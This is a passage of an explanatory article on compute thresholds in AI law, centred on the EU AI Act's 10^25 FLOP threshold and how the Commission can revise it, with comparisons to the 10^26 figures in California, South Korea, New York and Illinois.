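# Fixed and revisable compute and capability thresholds in AI law

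## What numeric thresholds in AI law do and why their meaning changes

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies extra duties to an AI model or presumes the model to be risky. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act, puts a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) in a stricter tier once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California and South Korea use a figure ten times higher. A capability threshold serves the same purpose but is based on a measured ability, such as a benchmark score or a dangerous skill.

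The effect of a fixed threshold changes over time because developers find better training methods and spend more on training. Legislators and researchers disagree over how to respond. Some would keep the threshold as it is, some would raise it as the most advanced models grow, some would lower it as training methods improve, and others would rather measure what models can do. They also disagree about whether thresholds that officials can revise tend to loosen, and about who should have the power to revise them.

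### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on a large body of data. A language model's data is mostly text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are calculations on numbers in a format that allows fractions.

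FLOP is a count of operations, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. A law review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an A100, an Nvidia processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single processor would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold, so developers run thousands of them in parallel.

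There are two common ways to estimate the total, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their actual speed and the time they ran. The parameter-based method starts from the size of the model and its data. For language models the usual shortcut is:

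training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the steps of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

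6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. Both figures are roughly four times the EU threshold and well below 10^26, so the choice of method makes no legal difference here, though it could for a model very close to a threshold.

It is harder to decide what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and exclude fine-tuning, the later, smaller rounds of training that adapt a model. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune the same model many times. By contrast, Recital 111 of the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total, and California's SB 53 (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws,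 also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

Erben and colleagues also favour a broad count, covering all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates unless a specific exclusion applies. Developments since 2024 support this approach. Capability gains used to come mainly from a distinct pre-training phase, they write, but now come increasingly from synthetic data and from methods in which a model generates its own training material. Some gains also come from letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, which even a broad count of training compute does not include.

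### Why legislators chose compute

The main scientific reason for basing thresholds on compute is what researchers call scaling laws. When developers increase compute along with data and parameters, the model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly. Practical abilities tend to improve too, though less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do, but a poor predictor of any particular skill.

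The other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, so a law can impose duties before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure, because a company that rents out computing power knows how much a customer used without needing to see the customer's code or data. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which makes evasion less useful.

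Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and direct estimates of risk track danger more closely than compute does, but object that both are much harder to measure and that nobody can fully test a model before it exists. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until release. They conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs.

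This kind of filter catches some models that pose little danger and misses some that pose a good deal. In 2024, Hooker questioned whether compute is a usable proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism neglects the threshold's function. Their reply works as long as the consequence of crossing the threshold is scrutiny. It would be much weaker if the law banned models above a certain size or declared smaller ones safe.

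### The thresholds in force in December 2026

The first compute threshold in operation was American. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later. Three laws with a compute threshold now apply:

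| Law | Threshold | Applies since | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, work to assess and reduce systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | A public report with each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; for developers with over $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework |
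| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, with two further conditions | 22 January 2026 | Risk management over the model's whole life, with results submitted to the science minister |

The compute threshold has a different legal role in the EU and California. In the EU, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so the law covers a general-purpose model above it without any finding about the model's capabilities. A revenue threshold then determines which developers have the heaviest duties.

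South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is one of several conditions. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* confirms that a model must meet all the conditions. A model above the threshold could therefore fall outside the rule once its technology is no longer state of the art. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally hold back investigations and fines.

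Two more American states have enacted the 10^26 figure, effective 1 January 2027. In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the state's law, whose definition IRMI reproduces, closely in line with California's. Illinois followed in July, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word and adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill of July 2026 published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, contains the same number, but Congress has not passed it.

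### Three changes that alter what a fixed number captures

Better algorithms increase what a model at a fixed compute threshold can do, while cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase how many developers reach it.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a law sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and better methods then double algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP now performs about as well as one that would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the old methods. A developer can also match the old 10^25 FLOP model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The text of the law is the same, but the weakest model it covers and the strongest model it doesn't cover are both more capable than before. By researchers' estimates, efficiency improves fast enough for this to matter within a few years of a law's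 passage.

Hardware and budgets work through a simpler relation:

compute a developer can afford = budget × operations per dollar

Suppose a dollar buys 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $50 million. If chips improve until a dollar buys twice as much, the same run costs $25 million, and every developer with between $25 million and $50 million to spend can now reach the threshold. Doubling every developer's budget at the old price would bring in the same developers. Neither change affects how capable a model a given method produces with 10^25 FLOP.

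*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. This outpaced the fall in the price of compute, so the cost of the largest runs rose steeply. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, enough to span the gap between the European and American thresholds. A threshold that covers only a handful of models when a legislature adopts it can therefore cover many more a few years later.

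Heim and Koessler describe the result as a growing burden, since less well-funded developers come into scope and regulators have more models to oversee. They attribute this to more efficient algorithms as well as cheaper hardware. The effect of algorithms is indirect, because a better training method does not make 10^25 operations cheaper. It can persuade more developers to pay for a run of that size by making the run more valuable, but it can also have the opposite effect if developers decide that a smaller run is good enough.

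### Relative and absolute thresholds

How officials should respond to these changes depends on the threshold's purpose. A relative threshold is meant to cover the most capable models at a given time (the frontier), whatever they can do. An absolute threshold is meant to cover every model above a set level of capability or risk, however many there are.

When a legislature first sets a threshold, one number can both track the frontier and cover models of a given capability, but the two purposes soon require different numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the compute of frontier models grows fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency doubles each year. After two years, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to keep its place relative to the frontier, but fall to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to keep covering models of the original capability. Those figures differ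 by a factor of 64, and a threshold left at 10^25 FLOP serves neither purpose exactly.

Erben and colleagues recommend the relative purpose. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly hard to use compute to track a fixed level of capability. California made much the same choice in SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature calls for legislation that tracks the frontier and avoids burdening smaller companies behind it. It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

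The AI Act is harder to classify because its threshold can be read as relative or absolute. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which is a relative standard. But the resulting duties concern systemic risk, and a model does not become less risky when a more capable one is released. The Commission can amend the threshold, and the two readings would lead it to move the number in opposite directions.

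Heim and Koessler consider it unclear in general whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the burden on smaller developers and evidence that the models in scope pose little danger are reasons to raise it. They also mention conditions outside the models that can change in either direction, such as how many malicious actors are willing and able to use AI and how well society can withstand attacks and accidents.

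### Recalibration and baseline creep

Revisions to a threshold can preserve a rule's purpose or gradually abandon it. Honest recalibration changes a threshold because the facts have changed, and the amount of risk the law allows stays the same unless it is openly changed. Baseline creep is a series of revisions, each measured against the situation just before it, that together allow more risk than the original rule did, without anyone deciding that they should.

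Creep can occur even when every revision passes a test. Suppose that a law exempts models below a threshold, and that the expected harm from the exempt models is 1.0 unit a year. Officials may raise the threshold whenever doing so adds no more than 20% to the current expected harm. If each revision adds the full 20%, the first brings the harm to 1.2, the second to 1.44, and the fifth to about 2.5, a level that nobody proposed or voted for. If officials had compared each revision with the original 1.0 instead, the first would have passed and the second would have failed.

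Recalibration can raise the threshold just as much. Suppose instead that new tests show the exempt models to be half as harmful as legislators had believed, with a true figure of 0.5. Officials could then raise the threshold until expected harm reached 1.0 and accept no more risk than the legislature intended. A legislature could also decide openly that the benefits justify 2.5 units of expected harm, which might be a bad decision but would not be creep.

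Regulators have no agreed unit for measuring expected harm. Someone reading the amended law sees only a larger number. They can tell recalibration from creep only if officials have stated their reasons and the baseline they used.

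## How the EU AI Act's threshold can be changed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. It would use a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of an EU law and which either the European Parliament or the Council (made up of the member states' governments) can block. By early December 2026, the Commission had not changed the threshold. The Act requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no date and does not make clear whether to raise or lower it. The Commission can also move individual models into or out of the stricter tier without changing the threshold.

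### How the Act classifies a model

Under Article 51(1), a model can enter the Act's stricter tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in two ways. Under point (a), it qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The compute threshold appears only in Article 51(2), as a presumption attached to point (a). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) shows otherwise.

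Exceeding the threshold is therefore evidence that a model meets the legal condition of having high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

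Recital 111 of the EU AI Act explains why legislators chose compute. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", judged by the state of the art when the Act entered into force in August 2024. It calls the number an "initial threshold", so legislators evidently expected it to change. It also says that a model's full range of capabilities may become clear only after release.

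In practice, the compute threshold matters more than this structure suggests. Article 51(1)(a) would cover a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it matched the most advanced models, but the Commission has not yet specified the tools and benchmarks for assessing this. Its guidelines for providers (European Commission, 2025) therefore require a provider to report a model only if it crosses the threshold or if the provider heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The guidelines count a modification as heavy if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A developer who matched the most advanced models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duty to report the model, and the Commission would have to discover it by other means.

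### A duty to amend without a deadline

Under Article 51(3), as published in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in the first two paragraphs and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It must do this in light of technological developments, "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The first paragraph contains no number, so the only figure the Commission can amend is 10^25.

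"Shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when that duty arises. The Commission's own explanations vary accordingly. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines says the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary". An older set of questions and answers from early 2025, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says only that the Commission "may update the threshold".

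The Act is stricter about the list of high-risk AI uses in Annex III, which the European Commission can also amend. The Commission acknowledges in its general FAQ on the Act that it must review that list every year, whereas Article 51(3) sets no review interval for the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may decide when to act if a law doesn't specify timing. Showing that the Commission had neglected its duty would therefore require showing that an amendment had become necessary, which depends on the threshold's purpose.

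The Commission has options besides changing the number. The questions and answers mention additional thresholds, and Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend the criteria for designating individual models. The Commission's guidelines also explain which computation providers count towards the existing threshold, so revising them can change which models exceed it. Suppose that a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and that new guidelines excluded an activity that accounted for a fifth of this. The total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

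Guidelines are easier to change than the Act because Parliament and the Council cannot veto them. They also carry less legal weight, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has already changed the compute figure that its guidelines use to help identify general-purpose models. It proposed a different value when it consulted the public in spring 2025, then changed it to 10^23 FLOP after concluding that some of its examples, small models from universities and non-profits, did not represent the models that the Act should cover.

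### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 governs how individual models enter and leave the tier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The provider reports the estimate to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example) and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 has to keep monitoring the total. Under the guidelines, all the provider's later training counts as part of the same model, so a model can cross the threshold after its release.

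The system depends on providers to report honestly. In November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

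When notifying the European Commission, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it bears the burden of proof. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can use actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as the model's architecture, size and training data to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission then decides whether these arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption of systemic risk, taking into account how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It does not accept safeguards as an argument. Providers must reduce the systemic risks of models in the tier, but doing so does not remove a model from it.

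The provider must comply with the stricter duties while it waits for the Commission's answer, and Article 52 sets no deadline for that answer. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments against classification, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification.

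Rebuttal becomes more useful as the threshold ages, because the guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If the largest training runs had reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a provider whose model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have a much better case than when the largest runs were barely above the threshold. A successful rebuttal can free one model from the stricter duties, as a higher threshold would for many models. But rebuttal is more burdensome, since each provider must gather evidence and meet those duties in the meantime.

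The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as belonging in the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who help enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Annex XIII lists the criteria. The end of Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Article 51(3) does not give the panel any part in amending the threshold.

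The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to report it. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. For a model designated under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. *Article 52* requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A provider whose model entered the tier by crossing the threshold has no equivalent right under Article 52, because its arguments must accompany the original notification. The developer of a model that was at the frontier in 2025 and has since fallen far behind would therefore have a particular interest in a higher threshold.

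### The Article 97 procedure

A delegated act changing the threshold would have to follow the procedure in Article 97. The Commission first consults experts appointed by the member states. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council simultaneously. Each has three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. An act adopted on 1 January could therefore enter into force in early April, or in early July after an extension. It could enter into force sooner if both institutions told the Commission they would not object.

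Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither institution objects in time, the act enters into force. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time, but revocation does not affect those already in force.

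The Commission's power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before a period ends. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before each period ends. For the first period, the report is due around the start of November 2028, and Parliament and the Council have until around the start of May 2029 to oppose renewal.

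Article 290 also reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Parliament and the Council allowed the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure, so they evidently considered it non-essential. The Commission could not use a delegated act to rewrite the definition of high-impact capabilities or abolish the stricter tier. It is less clear how far the Commission could move the number. A threshold so high that no model reached it would in effect abolish the tier, and would be hard to describe as reflecting the state of the art. A rise to 10^26, which outside experts have recommended, would be much easier to defend.

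### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but they left the threshold and the terms of the Commission's power to amend it unchanged. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the omnibus added or altered, and none are in Articles 51 or 52. The omnibus did amend Article 97, but only to cover the new delegated powers it gave the Commission under Articles 2(13) and 30(2).

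One of the new powers allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for AI systems where other EU product laws already provide equivalent protection. Under Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must ensure that this does not reduce the level of protection. Article 51(3) has no such safeguard. The Commission could raise the compute threshold by delegated act as long as the new threshold reflected the state of the art, without having to show that people remained as well protected as before.

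### Whether the state of the art points up or down

The Commission interprets the threshold as relative. Its guidelines state that it does not consider high-impact capabilities to be "a fixed level of capabilities" and that it expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Its questions and answers from early 2025 say that updates are meant to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". This is the more natural reading of Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by reference to those recorded in the most advanced models, because these change whenever someone trains a better model.

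The argument for an absolute reading starts from the harm the Act is meant to prevent. Article 3(65) refers to damage to health, safety and society, and the European Commission's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. On the Commission's reading, however, a model that helps someone develop such a weapon can lose its high-impact capabilities in the legal sense when rivals release better models. Because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, the model can then stop posing systemic risk in law even though it is as dangerous as before.

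One of the Commission's two partial answers to this is "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models", meaning that society may learn to cope with a given level of capability. This is plausible for some dangers. For instance, an older model is less useful to an attacker once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. But defences may not improve as fast as the most advanced models, which determine what counts as high-impact capabilities.

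The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, since it accepts that some of them may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). But Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, so this standard for capabilities also rises with the frontier. To designate a model whose capabilities fall short of it, the Commission would have to rely on the model's impact, which is easier to establish for a model with millions of users than for one that a few people could use to cause harm.

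Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises the uncertainty about these models instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. The phrase "reflect the state of the art" in Article 51(3) is an example. It requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should cover only the newest models, which would normally mean raising it, or all models that can do what the newest ones could do in 2024, which would mean lowering it.

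The article's two examples of technological change do not resolve this. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's capability depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms A. Let F be the compute of a frontier model. A developer who uses the same algorithms and wants to match that model needs:

A × C ≥ A × F, and therefore C ≥ F

The efficiency of the algorithms cancels out, because the frontier developer benefits from it as well. Now suppose that the developer only has to reach a fixed level of capability K:

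A × C ≥ K, and therefore C ≥ K ÷ A

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls as algorithms improve. Algorithmic improvements that all developers share are therefore a reason to amend the threshold only if it is meant to track such a level, in which case it should be lowered. But a developer with better algorithms than its rivals can match the frontier with less compute, so even a threshold meant to track the frontier might then have to be lowered.

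Increased hardware efficiency is an odder reason to amend the threshold, because neither formula contains a term for hardware. Better hardware only has an indirect effect: it lets the leading developers attempt larger training runs, which increases F, so a threshold that tracks the frontier should rise. A supporter of a lower threshold could reply that cheaper operations also bring dangerous models within reach of more people. Article 51(3) therefore gives one example that fits lowering an absolute threshold and another that more easily fits raising a relative one, with no rule for weighing them.

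### The pressure to raise the number

Governments began to press for an amendment before the threshold took effect. In a document of 20 January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that France wanted this done urgently. The same document called for a "legislative pause", which was compatible with the request because a delegated act would change the threshold without reopening the Act. Bertuzzi and Comte also note that the French economy ministry was trying to promote AI start-ups such as Mistral AI.

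By July 2025 Germany had joined the campaign. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the two governments explicitly wanted a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on local firms. Article 51(3) does not include lighter burdens among the grounds for changing the threshold, so a government with this aim would still have to argue that the state of the art had advanced. Bertuzzi also reports that specialists including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, favoured revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52(2) already contained one.

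The Commission planned to brief member states' representatives on an update at the AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, which later produced the omnibus. In October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six reports by outside experts on classifying general-purpose models, including the study on compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues.

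No amendment followed. In February 2026, an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex set out the year's priorities for secondary legislation under the Act. According to LexisNexis's summary of MLex's report, the priorities included a review of the compute threshold, while work on the criteria for systemic risk was among the items to put aside. A review does not commit the Commission to changing the threshold, and in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had made no such commitment, despite requests from experts and governments.

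Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. In early 2025 the Commission had described models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies". Growth on this scale is a good reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to single out the most advanced models, but not if it is meant to cover every model with the capabilities that originally worried legislators, since all of the new models may have them.

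### The position in December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use fines to enforce the duties attached to it. The latest meetings of the AI Board and the scientific panel gave no sign of an imminent change. Uuk's account of the Board's meeting on 18 November covers topics from AI literacy to autonomous vehicles, but not the threshold. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June, met on 23 November and discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its experts had also contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries into recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

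Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, its main page for providers, explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment but contains no list. Without a list, outsiders cannot check how many models the threshold now covers, or whether the Commission has designated any models below it.

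## The case for keeping the number fixed

The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25 FLOP by default since the AI Act entered into force in 2024, but there is a serious case for keeping it there on purpose. Developers can plan around a fixed number, and lobbyists have less to gain from attacking a number that is hard to move. Parties who disagree about the best number may still agree to keep the existing one. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year without any decision by officials. Its main drawback is that the regulator may end up supervising many old and ordinary models.

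### Planning around a known threshold

Developers commit to large training runs well in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan the necessary infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training begins and that training typically takes 2 to 6 months, so a project can last 5 to 18 months. Erben and colleagues also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. An 18-month project could therefore go through three reviews, and its developer could not be sure at the outset which duties would apply to the finished model. Under a fixed threshold, the developer would know those duties when it first budgeted for the project.

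Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators reduce this uncertainty by publishing non-binding projections of the future threshold, based on the growth of training compute. Developers would still bear the risk that the projections turn out wrong, a risk that a fixed number removes.

Predictability is a better argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. Lowering it can put a developer under the stricter duties halfway through training, while raising it at most wastes some of the developer's preparation. A threshold can also be predictable without being fixed. If a law doubled the number every January, developers could work out the figure for any future date.

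### Less to gain from lobbying

A company has more reason to lobby over a threshold that officials can easily change. Suppose that leaving the stricter tier would save a company €10 million and that a lobbying campaign costs €1 million. If officials can change the threshold themselves and the campaign has a one-in-five chance of success, its expected benefit is €2 million, twice its cost. If a change requires a new law and the chance falls to one in fifty, the expected benefit is only €200,000, and the company is better off accepting the threshold.

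Revisable thresholds also give companies subtler ways to influence the number. Erben and colleagues consider three methods of revision and find a weakness of this kind in each. If the threshold automatically follows the largest known training run, leading developers can affect it by choosing what to disclose. If reviews have set dates, developers can time their projects and disclosures around them. If an expert body can revise the number at any time, a company can try to sway the decision by revealing a capability without deploying it. Erben and colleagues still prefer the expert body because they think its ability to respond quickly outweighs these problems. Their warnings are based on companies' incentives, and the record of revisable limits in other fields is a better guide to how often such tactics succeed.

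The EU's threshold is not especially hard to change, since the Commission can do so by delegated act, and France and Germany have already pressed for a higher one. Parliament and the Council would have to withdraw the Commission's power to keep the threshold fixed. Even then, they could change it themselves, and the Digital Omnibus shows they are willing to reopen the law. Lobbyists could also target the Commission's guidelines on what counts as training compute.

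### A number on which parties can agree

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. For example, two people who lose each other in a strange town may both walk to the main square because each expects the other to go there. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often solve coordination problems by picking an outcome that stands out for reasons other than its payoff.

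A threshold of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would be just as easy to defend on technical grounds as 10^25, but 10^25 is a round number and is already law. If one group of governments wanted 5 × 10^24, another 5 × 10^25 and a third 10^26, each might still accept 10^25 because it expected the others to accept it and feared that reopening the question would lead to a worse number. If they then agreed to move to 3 × 10^25, they could reasonably expect another move soon afterwards, and they would be less committed to the new number than to the old one.

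The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, argues that a slope can be slippery even when there is a principled stopping point, because the outcome depends on whether citizens, judges and legislators are likely to stop there. By the same reasoning, a well-argued revision to a compute threshold can still weaken it if the revision changes what people expect to happen next.

People who study limits on AI have discussed this trade-off in terms of red lines or bright lines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, found participants divided over red lines that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another participant thought that making a line more concrete inherently loosens its connection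 to the abstract risk behind it. Both remarks fit a fixed compute threshold, which is easy to apply and hard to argue with but measures danger only indirectly.

Writers who choose a threshold from scratch do not agree on one number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. Of those four, two would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. Licensing or monitoring would begin at levels ranging from 10^22 to 10^25. If 10^25 is a focal point in Europe, that is because the AI Act uses it, not because experts agree on it.

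Even supporters of hard limits expect to revise them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains this choice partly to help future negotiators or regulators who would modify the figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI development by limiting compute, warns that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

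The spread of 10^26 through American law is better evidence that a number can become a focal point. President Trump revoked the executive order that introduced the figure, so nothing obliged California, New York and Illinois to use it, yet all three did, as did South Korea. They may also have wanted to spare developers from following different rules in each place. But this example weakens the case for keeping 10^25 in particular, because the EU could move to 10^26, another well-known number, and plausibly stop there. A move to 3 × 10^25 would leave it with a number that nobody else uses.

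### Wider coverage without a decision

A fixed threshold can quickly come to cover many more models, as happened with a lower one, 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission's guidelines now use to help identify general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, which draws on the non-profit research institute's database, counts two models trained with more than that amount in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. Another 94 had probably passed the threshold by 2024.

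Under a fixed threshold, the law's coverage widens over time, which is an advantage for anyone worried about weak regulation. A regulator that is understaffed or too close to the industry will often do nothing, and coverage will widen anyway. Those who want narrower coverage have to propose a change and give reasons for it.

However, the threshold becomes stricter only in that the law covers more models each year. As training methods improve, the strongest model the law leaves out also becomes more capable.

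### How many models exceed the thresholds

The most detailed forecast for both thresholds comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Their method treats compute as a budget and asks how many models of each size the budget can pay for:

1. They project the total compute used for AI. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while another forecast put future growth in AI compute at 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year.
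2. They allot 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
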